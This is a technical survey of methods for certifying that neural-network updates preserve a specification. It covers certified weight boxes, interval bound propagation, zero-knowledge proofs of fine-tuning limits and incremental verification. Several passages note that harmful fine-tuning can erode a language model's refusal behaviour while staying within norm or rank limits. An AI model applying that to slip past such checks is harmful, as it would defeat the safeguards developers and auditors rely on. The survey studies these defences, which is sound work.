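Random noise is a reasonable test for updates that have no preferred direction. Quantisation may be such an update, since there is no obvious reason for rounding errors to line up with the directions that damage refusal, but none of these studies checked. A wide basin is at best weak evidence that a model can be fine-tuned without losing its safety behaviour.

Distance is informative when the model, the data and the training method stay the same. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with the small model, forgetting grew steadily as each run moved further from its starting point. When the kind of data differs, distance can rank updates in the wrong order. For example, the harmful run was much shorter (0.071) than the official update (152).

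Training budgets come closest to what a developer wants to know, because they account for the direction in which real data move the weights. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model can train a copy on a small sample of the data and measure its attack success rate. This takes little compute and needs no theory of weight space, but it can underestimate the damage from the full dataset. With LoRA, the original Llama 3.1 model's attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 examples, lower than before fine-tuning, and 44.8% after 5,000. When all parameters were trained, 100 examples did about as much damage as 5,000.

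## Can an update be proved safe before it is made?

Training a copy of a model on a sample of the new data shows how one planned update is likely to behave. It does not help a developer whose next dataset does not exist yet, a developer who lets customers fine-tune the model on private data, or a medical device maker who wants future changes approved in advance. All three need a guarantee that covers every possible update, and the obvious way to get one is to restrict how an update may change the model.

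Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, make this precise. Let $\phi(\theta,x,y)$ measure how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. For accuracy, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be any procedure that takes the current parameters and a new dataset $\mathcal{D}'$ and returns a change to the parameters. The procedure is a safe update mechanism if

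$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta + \mathcal{M}(\theta,\mathcal{D}'),\,x,\,y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \mathcal{D}',$$

where the average runs over data from the original task and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable error rate.

"Every dataset" includes one that an attacker has designed. It also includes an empty one, so the current model must already meet the specification. The definition doesn't require the updated model to learn the new data, so a procedure that never changes the model is safe. The practical problem is to find a safe mechanism that still allows the model to learn.

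### A region where every model is safe

A locally invariant domain is a connected region of weight space that contains the current model and in which every model meets the specification. Any update that ends inside the region is safe, whatever data or algorithm produced it. The guarantee applies to each model in the region, whereas the randomised-smoothing bound applies only to the average of many noisy copies of the model.

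The worst direction limits a model's update tolerance, but a safe region can extend much further in harmless directions. The true safe region of a neural network usually has an irregular shape that no one can compute, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a large box inside it. A box gives each parameter its own interval, within which it can move independently of the others.

Developers can certify all of the infinitely many models in a box at once with interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network's calculation with a range. The range of a sum runs from the sum of the lower ends to the sum of the upper ends. The range of a product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products made by multiplying an end of one range by an end of the other.

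A classifier with a single neuron, $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, assigns an input to one category if $z$ is positive and to the other if $z$ is negative. Suppose training has set $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = -1$ and $b = 0$, and an update may change each parameter by up to $r$. Then $z$ stays within $r(|x_1| + |x_2| + 1)$ of its current value.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Correct sign | Current output | Range for $r = 0.2$ | Correct for every model if $r$ is below |
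|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | + | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 0.60 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | − | −0.5 | −1.1 to 0.1 | 0.167 |
| (2, 1) | + | 3.0 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 0.75 |
| (−1, 1) | − | −3.0 | −3.6 to −2.4 | 1.00 |

At $r = 0.2$, every model in the box classifies three of the four inputs correctly, so the certified accuracy is 75%. A specification of 100% accuracy on these inputs requires $r$ below 0.167. This limit equals the neuron's update tolerance if the size of an update is defined as the largest change to any one parameter.

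In a deeper network, the output ranges of one layer become the input ranges of the next. Common activation functions never decrease as their input grows, so applying them to both ends of a range gives the new range. If the correct category's lowest possible score at the last layer is higher than the highest possible score of every other category, every model in the box classifies that input correctly. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

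The result can be pessimistic even for one neuron. At $r = 0.7$, each of the first two inputs in the table can be misclassified, so the certified accuracy is 50%. But the first is misclassified only if the parameters decrease and the second only if they increase, so no single model in the box misclassifies both. The true worst-case accuracy is 75%. Interval bound propagation uses the worst parameters for each input separately, so it can underestimate the worst-case accuracy but never overestimate it.

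### The search for a useful box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a large box with a primal-dual method, which turns the specification into a price. Write $\alpha$ for the ends of all the intervals, $|T(\alpha)|$ for the size of the box and $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ for the worst score that interval bound propagation allows on an example. The search works on

$$L(\alpha,\lambda) = |T(\alpha)| + \lambda\left(\delta - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_{\text{IBP}}(T(\alpha),x_i,y_i)\right).$$

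One step changes the box to increase $L$. The next raises the penalty weight $\lambda$ if the box violates the specification and lowers it otherwise. When $\lambda$ is low, the box grows. Once the box covers too many bad models, $\lambda$ rises and the box shrinks again. (The two update formulas in the article have the opposite signs, as they would if $L$ were multiplied by −1.)

These steps need gradients, but accuracy changes in jumps, so the search uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer instead. The search can stop slightly outside the specification, so a final check calculates the certified accuracy of the finished box.

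The largest box may be nearly useless. In the one-neuron example, let the three parameters have different half-widths $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_b$. The second input stays correct if

$$0.5\,r_1 + 1.5\,r_2 + r_b < 0.5.$$

If we measure a box's size by the sum of its half-widths, equal half-widths give a total of just under 0.5. Freezing $w_2$ and $b$ and making the half-width of $w_1$ as large as possible gives almost 1.0, the largest total possible. But this box is the worst choice if the next task requires a change in $b$.

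Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw the same thing in a real search. The box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room for the next task appeared early. Later steps mostly widened the intervals of parameters that hardly affected the output. They therefore save checkpoints of the box regularly, stop the search early and certify each checkpoint. During the next update, they use whichever checkpoint is nearest to the proposed parameters or gives the lowest loss on the new data.

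The developer can also steer the search by freezing the parameters that matter most for the old task, so that the rest can have wider intervals. If some data from the next task are available, the developer can instead give wider intervals to the parameters that matter most for learning it.

### Clamping an update, and the room left for the next

Once a box exists, the developer can easily enforce it by moving any parameter outside its interval to the nearest endpoint after each training step. This is a form of the projection used in adaptive control.

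Suppose the neuron's box has $r = 0.15$ and an update proposes $w_1 = 2.6$, $w_2 = -0.9$ and $b = 0.4$. The output for the second input would then be 0.35, which has the wrong sign. Projection returns $w_1 = 2.15$, $w_2 = -0.9$ and $b = 0.15$, which give an output of −0.125, and this is still correct. If the update had proposed $b = -0.4$ instead, the outputs for all four inputs would have stayed correct without projection, but projection would still have reduced the change.

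In continual learning, a model learns several tasks in turn, and each task needs its own box. To remain safe on all of them, the model must keep its parameters in the intersection of the boxes. Suppose the neuron learns its second task at the projected values above, and the new task tolerates changes of up to 0.1 in each parameter.

| Parameter | First box | Second box | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
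| $w_1$ | 1.85 to 2.15 | 2.05 to 2.25 | 2.05 to 2.15 |
| $w_2$ | −1.15 to −0.85 | −1.00 to −0.80 | −1.00 to −0.85 |
| $b$ | −0.15 to 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

The volume of the intersection is about one eighteenth of the first box. Since $w_1$ and $b$ are now at the upper ends of their intervals, a third task can only lower them. Each further task can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it.

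With the ν-gap, engineers could recover an update budget by measuring the loop again. Here, developers can compute a new box around the current parameters, but they need examples from every earlier task, so they can't do this if they have deleted the old data, perhaps for privacy reasons. In one version of their method, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues keep a buffer of 1,000, 5,000 or 15,000 examples and use it to recompute the box when the model cannot reach a target accuracy on the new task inside the current one.

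### What the experiments found

Split-MNIST divides handwritten digits into five tasks, each with one odd and one even digit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They used three setups. In the first, the network was given the pair each digit came from. In the second, it only had to distinguish odd from even. In the third, it had to identify the digit from all those seen so far.

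When the model knew the pair, all the continual-learning methods worked well. In the odd-or-even version, the boxes had an average accuracy similar to established methods without guarantees and better preserved performance on the first task. Naming the digit was harder for every method, and here a large buffer helped most.

A smaller experiment on recognising digits gives a clearer idea of how much accuracy is lost on a new task. With only two tasks and no steering, the model averaged 20% accuracy on the second. Freezing the 5% of parameters that mattered most for the first task raised this to 39%. When the researchers used data from the second task to choose which parameters to leave free, and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy reached 73%. The standard deviations over 15 runs were 15 to 25 percentage points, so even the steered search often left too little room to learn the second task.

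Part of the difficulty came from the starting model. After the first task, it was so confident in the first two digits that its parameters had to change a lot before it predicted any other digit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore penalized confident answers to random noise during the initial training. A developer who plans to certify a region can take this step before there is anything to update.

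For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they used ResNet18, a much larger image network. They trained the whole network on the first task and only its last layer after that. Their method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives at judging whether a picture showed an animal, although its guaranteed accuracy was lower than what the alternatives actually achieved. The article's main text and appendix describe this experiment differently. The main text has ten categories randomly allocated to five tasks, while the appendix lists four hand-picked pairs of an animal and a vehicle and calls the trained part a multi-layer classifier.

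The language experiments also kept the large model fixed. Language models from five companies turned each text into a list of numbers, and a single linear layer used those numbers to classify the text as hateful or not. The researchers trained this layer on one dataset of comments, certified a box for it, and updated it on each of five other datasets. They did the same with a layer that classified texts as positive, neutral or negative, training it first on English and then on other languages. The boxes guaranteed a substantial share of the original accuracy, and the updates sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data.

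In the hate-speech comparison, the reference line comes from one embedding model, M2-BERT, updated with a method that has no guarantee. Some of the certified classifiers matched or beat it, but they used other embedding models, so the comparison does not show how much the box reduces performance. Comparing the same embedding model with and without a box would show this.

In these experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified the accuracy of a small classifier. They describe the results as evidence that alignment-preserving guarantees are possible in real systems built on language models. But a guarantee that a chat model will keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning would have to cover changes throughout the network and whole generated answers, which is far more than these experiments covered.

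### Why depth makes the bounds loose

The linear layers in the language experiments are the easiest case because, with fixed inputs and one layer of weights, the range for each input is exact, as it was for the single neuron. In deeper networks, interval bound propagation treats quantities that vary together as if they varied independently.

Suppose a hidden neuron's output lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the next layer makes two copies of it and subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4.

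This error grows from layer to layer. If a layer has weights with centres $W$ and half-widths $R$, and its inputs have centres $z$ and half-widths $s$, the half-widths of its outputs are

$$|W|\,s + R\,|z| + R\,s.$$

The first term multiplies the incoming uncertainty by the absolute values of the weights, so errors cannot cancel. In a layer with 400 inputs and weights of typical size 0.05, an uncertainty of $s$ in every input becomes $400 \times 0.05 \times s = 20s$ in each output. Independent random errors of that size would largely cancel, leaving an error near $s$. After two such layers, the bound has grown by a factor of $20^2 = 400$.

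An interval in an early layer passes through every later layer, so it uses up far more of the allowance than the same interval near the output. The search therefore makes the early intervals very narrow. As Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge, the early layers of a deep network can become effectively frozen. In that case the certificate is still valid, but the developer gains little over fine-tuning only the last layer.

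### The data behind the certificate

Interval bounds cover only the examples used to calculate them, while the definition of a safe update covers all data from the old task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues extend the result to all of that data with a standard statistical inequality, which adds an allowance that depends on the number of examples.

If the box is chosen in advance, one fresh sample is enough to certify every future update that stays inside it, even updates designed by someone who has seen the sample, because the score $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ already covers every model in the box. The sample has to be independent of the choice of box, because a box that just fits its own examples will tend to do worse on new ones. For example, the neuron's box with $r = 0.15$ has a certified accuracy of 100% on the four inputs used to choose it. A fifth input, (0.6, 1.1), has a positive correct sign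 and a current output of 0.1, but the output stays positive throughout the box only if $r$ is below 0.037.

The article's text requires data held out from training, but the algorithm in its appendix uses the same dataset to train the model and to search for the box. The article describes no separate data for certifying the box after the search, and its lists of experimental settings include no confidence level. If the experiments followed that algorithm, the certificates hold for the examples used but have not been proved to hold for new data from the same task.

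Checkpointing also lets the developer choose among saved boxes. For CIFAR-10, the settings specify 200 search steps with a box saved every two steps, which makes 100 boxes. If each certificate has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could in principle be as high as 100%, and the developer may pick a box whose certificate is wrong.

The repair is easy when old data are plentiful. A developer can divide the data into three parts, using one to train the model, one to find the boxes and one only to certify them. If the developer chooses among 100 boxes, each certificate should have a failure probability of 0.01% instead of 1%, which makes the statistical allowance only 41% larger.

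The version with a buffer is harder to repair. It draws 200 stored examples per task for each new box, and at 99% confidence the allowance for sampling error with 200 examples is already about 11 percentage points. Repeated draws from the same buffer are also not independent of the boxes calculated earlier.

### InterContiNet

The idea of boxes in weight space is older. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, which trains the centres of the intervals and then gives every interval the largest width that fits inside the box from the previous task. It then shrinks the widths until the certified accuracy reaches a set fraction of the model's actual accuracy. In one example, the model has an accuracy of 95.3% and the fraction is 95%, so the guarantee is $0.95 \times 95.3\% \approx 90.5\%$.

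This method finds an acceptable box but does not try to find the largest one. Shrinking can also leave almost no room. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed in their experiments. InterContiNet was also slower, taking 52 seconds to calculate a box for Split-MNIST, compared with 13 seconds for the primal-dual search.

InterContiNet's results depend heavily on how hard the problem is. On Split-MNIST, when it was given the pair each digit came from, its average accuracy was 98.9%, the best of the continual-learning methods in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, with the pair again given, it reached 72.6%, against 93.0% for a method without guarantees.

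The CIFAR-10 guarantees were very weak. Wołczyk and colleagues set the required fraction to 10% for these experiments, so the guaranteed accuracy on each pair of categories was at most 10%, whereas guessing would give 50%. In some cases they also had to slow the shrinking by using a learning rate for the widths as low as $10^{-20}$, compared with 1,000 in one of the digit experiments. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute this to loose interval bounds.

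Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. They calculate their guarantees on the training data, so the guarantees may not hold for new data. Their method also cannot handle batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a layer's outputs using running averages, because those averages may change later in ways the box does not cover. Freezing the averages after the first task might solve this.

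### Bounding the training run

The boxes described so far limit where an update may end, and projection keeps it there. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a box that contains every model a known training run could produce if someone changed part of its data, then checks the specification over that box. If the specification holds throughout, no projection is necessary.

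The analysis covers three kinds of change to at most $n$ examples in each batch, the group of examples used for one training step. Someone might alter examples within set limits, remove them, or replace them with anything. Replacement could have an unlimited effect, so in that case training has to clip each example's gradient to a fixed range.

The calculation starts from a box of zero width, because the initial parameters are known. Suppose a batch of four examples gives gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for a parameter with value 2. The average is 3, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameter to 1.7. If someone can remove one example, the average can be as low as 2 (without the 6) or as high as 3.67 (without the 1), so the parameter ends between 1.633 and 1.8. In the next step the parameters are already uncertain, so interval bound propagation has to compute a range for each gradient before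 averaging. The box therefore widens as training goes on.

The method also picks the worst examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker would have to choose one set for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues measured how much such simplifications widen the intervals, using a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, where an attacker could flip one label. Interval arithmetic took about two seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 339.7, while an exact optimisation took 54 minutes and gave 15.3. They also retrained the model with each possible flip, and at least one run reached each end of the exact intervals.

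The fine-tuning examples are closer to practice. One network distinguished normal from abnormal retinal scans and then learned a new type of abnormality, with training limited to its last layer. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new type. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, the certified accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before the update, so the update was an improvement even in the worst case. Another network predicted a car's steering angle and adapted to a video with difficult lighting. Its certified error grew quickly with the size of the label errors allowed.

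These guarantees assume that the starting parameters, the order of the data and the training settings stay the same. The bounds are looser with more training steps, smaller batches or more than two categories. The main limitation is that the developer has to know nearly all the data in advance, so the method suits retraining on a dataset that may contain some corrupted examples but cannot cover a customer's unknown data.

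### Proving that an update stayed within limits

A developer who publishes a safe region still has to trust that others stay inside it. If a company fine-tunes the model and keeps the new parameters secret, an auditor cannot inspect them directly. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company publishes a commitment, which fixes its parameters without disclosing them, and a proof that they differ from the original model only in a permitted way.

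An update can be limited in three ways. A norm limit caps the length of the change to a block of parameters, and a sparsity limit caps how many parameters change. A rank limit suits LoRA, which changes a weight matrix by adding a few simple matrices, each the product of a column and a row. The limit caps the number of these matrices. To check a rank of 8, the company encodes the change and its eight pieces as polynomials, and the auditor tests at a random point whether the pieces add up to the change. If they don't, the test almost always fails.

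Shang and colleagues tested a prototype on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, after fine-tuning it with LoRA. The proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the full list of changes. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so the times for a real system would differ. In another test, it rejected all 500 rank-16 updates that were falsely labelled as rank 8.

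The norm check looks less reliable. It adds up all the parameter changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this 40 times, and accepts the update if every total is below a threshold. Shang and colleagues claim that this catches almost all updates well over the limit, and report that it rejected 498 of 500 updates whose norm was 1.5 times the limit. But their proof sketch treats an upper bound on the chance of a large total as a lower bound. Their stated settings put the threshold at about 4.4 times the norm limit. If the change is spread over many parameters, as in their test, each total is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the norm. For an update at 1.5 times the limit, at least one of 40 totals would then exceed the threshold only about 13% of the time, so the reported rejection rate does not fit the published procedure. Reliable rejection would require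 a norm nearly three times the limit.

Even a perfect check would show only that the update obeyed the limit. Shang and colleagues say this and recommend testing behaviour separately. Chen and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5-7B far less than an official update did, so any norm limit on the whole model that allows the official update also allows the harmful one. A rank limit does not protect refusal either, because LoRA fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened refusal in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

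A limit on updates would guarantee behaviour if every update within it ended inside a certified region. If the region is a box, a safe norm limit is the smallest half-width of any parameter's interval, which is 0.15 for the neuron. In a deep network with frozen early layers, the smallest half-width is close to zero, and so is the limit. Proving directly that each parameter lies in its own interval would be more useful, but none of the three kinds of proof does this.

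## How can a proof be redone cheaply after an update?

A certified box covers only the updates that end inside it, and in a deep network it may allow almost no change. A developer who needs a larger update has to prove the specification again for the new version. Proving that one image keeps its label under small changes can take more than a minute even for a small network, and a specification may cover hundreds of images. But the old and new networks usually behave alike on most inputs, so some of the work done for the old proof should still be useful.

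### Branch and bound

Most exact verifiers are built for networks with the ReLU activation function, which passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and linear in both states. Verification is difficult because, over a whole set of inputs, many neurons can be on for some inputs and off for others.

In branch and bound, the verifier calculates a lower bound on the output. If the bound is too low to prove the specification, the verifier picks one undecided neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and calculates a new bound for each. It repeats this until it has proved every case or found an input that violates the specification.

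Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and the output

$$z = 1.7 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

The specification is that $z$ is always positive. The first two ReLU terms can each reach 1, but never for the same $x_1$. Interval bounds don't account for this, so they give a lower bound on $z$ of $1.7 - 1 - 1 - 0.5 = -0.8$. Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of $x_2$ and then on the sign of $x_1$.

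| Case | Lower bound on $z$ | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | −0.8 | split on $x_2$ |
| $x_2 \ge 0$ | −0.8 | split on $x_1$ |
| $x_2 < 0$ | −0.3 | split on $x_1$ |
| $x_2 \ge 0$, $x_1 \ge 0$ | 0.2 | proved |
| $x_2 \ge 0$, $x_1 < 0$ | 0.2 | proved |
| $x_2 < 0$, $x_1 \ge 0$ | 0.7 | proved |
| $x_2 < 0$, $x_1 < 0$ | 0.7 | proved |

These seven cases form a tree, with "all inputs" at the root and the four proved cases as its leaves. Every input belongs to one of the leaves, so the proof is complete after seven bound calculations.

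Once a verifier has split every neuron, the network is linear in each case and the verifier can calculate the answer exactly. Given enough time, the search therefore always ends in a proof or a real counterexample. But a network with 300 neurons could require $2^{300}$ cases, so a practical search depends on choosing splits that settle cases early. The split on $x_2$ was a poor choice because it didn't help with the case $x_2 \ge 0$, and the verifier still had to split on $x_1$ twice.

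### IVAN: starting from the old tree

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, present a tool called IVAN that saves this tree and uses it to verify the updated network. Suppose an update changes the example to

$$z = 1.7 - 1.05\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 0.95\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) - 0.55\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

Starting again from the root would take seven calculations. Starting from the four old leaves takes four, and the resulting bounds (0.1, 0.2, 0.65 and 0.75) are all positive.

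IVAN also prunes the tree. It scores each old split by the smaller of the bound's increases in the two cases. The split on $x_2$ raised the bound by 0 in one case and 0.5 in the other, so its score is 0. Both splits on $x_1$ score 1.0. IVAN removes any split that scores at or below a threshold $\theta$ and keeps the branch whose bound was closer to the bound before the split, here $x_2 \ge 0$. The pruned tree has one split, on $x_1$, and two leaves with new bounds of 0.1 and 0.2. The new proof takes two calculations instead of seven. In Ugare and colleagues' own example, the number falls from nine to three.

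If a leaf fails on the new network, IVAN keeps splitting, but in a different order. A verifier normally ranks neurons by a heuristic score $H$. IVAN replaces it with

$$H_\Delta = \alpha H + (1-\alpha)(H_{\text{obs}} - \theta),$$

where $H_{\text{obs}}$ is the average improvement from splitting that neuron in the old proof and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the old heuristic keeps.

IVAN uses the old tree only as a starting point. It recalculates the bound at every leaf for the new network, and the leaves cover all the inputs whichever network the tree came from, so a badly chosen tree can waste time but cannot make the proof wrong. Each version gets its own full proof, so repeated updates don't use up the guarantee the way they used up the guaranteed margin with the ν-gap.

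For updates to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove how large the change can be before the old tree might need further splits. In the example, the limit is the lowest bound at any leaf, 0.2, divided by the greatest length of the vector of hidden outputs, $\sqrt{2}$, which gives 0.14. The three weights each changed by 0.05, so the change had length 0.087 and the four old leaves were certain to suffice. This limit is also a lower bound on the update tolerance of the last layer, and a developer can get it from the first proof with little extra computation.

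### Which updates did IVAN speed up?

The main experiments tested whether classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10) keep the same label when every pixel can change slightly. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than the same verifier starting from scratch, so a figure below 1 means reuse slowed verification down.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
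|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

For the "random" columns, Ugare and colleagues perturbed every weight by the given percentage. On 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where the verifier splits the input ranges instead of the neurons, IVAN was 9.5 times faster after 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times faster after 8-bit rounding.

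Most of the time saved comes from a few hard problems. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, because pruning had cut a tree of 345 cases to 28, of which only the 14 leaves needed a calculation. In the same experiment, 83 easier problems ran little or no faster, but together they took only 16 seconds.

None of these updates was retraining. Ugare and colleagues argue that randomly changing every weight by 2% alters a network more than quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning does in practice. That may be true of the total size of the change, but random changes to a neuron's many input weights largely cancel out, while training moves the weights together. Fine-tuning could therefore switch the state of many more neurons than a random change of the same size. Running IVAN on a series of fine-tuned versions of a network would test this.

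When an update has broken the property, the developer wants to find a counterexample quickly, and searching in a good order matters more than keeping the tree small. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, rank the cases in the old tree by depth and by how far the bound fell short. A bad bound deep in the tree is more suspicious, because the verifier has already removed much of the imprecision that could explain it. Their tool, Olive, has one variant that always searches the most suspicious cases first and another that also tries less suspicious ones, since the old tree may be a poor guide. They tested it on 1,445 problems with 15 networks, which were made by pruning or quantising five originals, so these updates were not retraining either. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when a counterexample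 existed and about as fast when the property held.

### Verifying a network while it learns

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) considers a network updated by gradient training. The network predicts how a person near a robot will move, and it adapts to that person at every time step. The specification keeps the predicted velocities and accelerations within a plausible range. The robot should not act on a prediction from an unverified version of the network, so verification has to keep pace with the learning.

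Wei and Liu's simplest way to save computation is to reuse the regions into which the verifier divided the inputs at the previous step. They also replace each weight with an interval and verify the resulting interval network, so the proof holds for every version whose weights stay inside the intervals. This gives a small certified box around the current weights, which is rebuilt as the network changes. In the example above, if each of the three original weights can move by up to $r$, the lowest bound is $0.2 - 2r$, so any $r$ below 0.1 works. Intervals with $r = 0.06$ would have covered the update without any new calculation. Around the updated weights, the lowest bound is $0.1 - 2r$, so $r$ has to stay below 0.05. A verifier can build the next interval network in the background while the current one is still valid.

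The verifier can also store the ranges that reach the last layer, then recalculate just the final step if only that layer changes. Wei and Liu call this incremental computation. They measured the average verification time over 100 updates of a four-layer network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer.

| Method | All layers learn | Only the last layer learns |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 11.55 s | 11.40 s |
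| Reused regions | 3.90 s | 3.94 s |
| Reused regions and interval network | 0.43 s | 0.38 s |
| Reused regions and incremental computation | not applicable | 0.47 s |
| All three | not applicable | 0.12 s |

The speed-ups are much larger than IVAN's, but each update was a single small training step, with a learning rate of 0.001. When Wei and Liu made the weights change up to five times as fast, the interval network saved less. The time per update for an image classifier fell from 74.8 seconds to 7.8, which is still too slow for live video.

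The proofs also didn't cover the motion predictor's whole input set. Even when it started from scratch, the verifier settled only 93.7% of the set within its computing limit, and using the interval network lowered this to 93.1%. The remaining inputs may well be safe, but a robot that acts only on verified predictions would have to treat them as unsafe.

### Bounding the change in the output

Differential verification bounds how far the outputs of the old and new networks can differ on the same input. Suppose a classifier's score for "stop sign" exceeds its score for "speed limit" by at least 0.8 for every input in some region. If an update can change that difference by at most 0.3 anywhere in the region, the new difference is at least $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, so "stop sign" still scores higher throughout. This subtraction requires a bound on the change in the difference itself. If the developer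 knows only that each score changes by at most 0.3, the difference could shrink by as much as 0.6, to 0.2.

The bound also has to come from analysing the two networks together. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the old output lies between 0.2 and 1.7 and the new one between 0.1 and 1.7. Subtracting these ranges suggests that the output might have changed by anything from −1.6 to 1.5, which is useless. But the hidden neurons are the same in both networks, so the change is

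$$-0.05\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 0.05\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) - 0.05\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),$$

which lies between −0.10 and 0.05. The new output is therefore at least $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. A single calculation without any splits has reached the same bound as the pruned tree.

When earlier layers change too, the verifier has to follow the difference through the network. If a layer's weights change from $W$ to $W'$ and its inputs from $v$ to $v'$, then

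$$W'v' - Wv = W'(v'-v) + (W'-W)v .$$

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the new weights. A ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs, but multiplication by $W'$ can, so bounds on the effect of changes to early layers loosen with depth, as interval bounds do. ReluDiff, a 2020 tool, introduced this form of verification. It splits the input region where the bound is too loose. A successor, NeuroDiff, made the approach more scalable, according to Ugare and colleagues.

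With this method, repeated updates use up the margin. If every update can change the stop-sign difference by 0.3, the guarantee falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2, so it does not cover a third update. As with the ν-gap, a direct comparison with the baseline may recover some of the loss. Otherwise the developer needs a new proof, which IVAN could help produce.

### The same subtraction with random samples

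Randomised smoothing can also protect a classifier against altered inputs if the noise is added to the input instead of the parameters. If the most common label has a probability of at least $p$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no change to the input shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter that label. Estimating $p$ normally takes thousands of runs, which the developer would have to repeat after an update.

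In 2024, Ugare and others published an incremental version that uses how often the old and new networks disagree. If the old network labels at least 95% of noisy copies correctly, and the new network disagrees with it on at most 1%, then the new network is right on at least 94%. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the guaranteed distance falls from 0.82 to 0.78.

Redoing the proof takes fewer noisy copies because it takes fewer samples to show that an event is rare than to estimate a larger probability precisely. If the two networks agree on 690 noisy copies in a row, the developer can be 99.9% confident that they disagree on at most 1%. Estimating a probability near 95% to within one percentage point at the same confidence would take about 4,500 copies. Either estimate can be wrong, so their chances of error add up, to 0.2% if the old estimate was also made at 99.9% confidence. If the networks often disagree,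 the saving disappears and much of the guaranteed distance is lost.

### Templates from the middle of a network

Some specifications require hundreds of proofs about the same image, such as one for each place where someone could stick a patch. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, noticed that these proofs overlap increasingly in later layers. They prove that every value in a set at some intermediate layer, called a template, leads to the right label. If the range of values for another patch position falls inside the template, the verifier can stop there. In one digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, the ranges for a two-by-two patch fell inside those for an ordinary small perturbation 61% of the time at the first layer and 83% at the fifth.

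A tool called FANC applies a similar idea across networks. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as adapting the original network's templates to similar networks. If an update changes the later layers, the old proof of a template is no longer valid and the verifier has to prove the template again, but one new proof can then cover many stickers. FANC handles only certain specifications, such as patches and rotations, and works with incomplete verifiers, which may fail to prove a property that holds.

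Templates don't always save time. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, model the speed-up on a single network of $L$ layers as

$$\frac{1}{1 + c - \rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}},$$

where $k$ is the template's layer, $\rho$ the share of proofs that can stop there, and $c$ the cost of making and checking templates as a fraction of ordinary verification. With seven layers, a template at the third and $c = 0.1$, a match rate of 80% makes verification 1.6 times faster, and a match rate of 10% makes it 4% slower. For an updated network, $c$ would also have to include the cost of proving the templates again.

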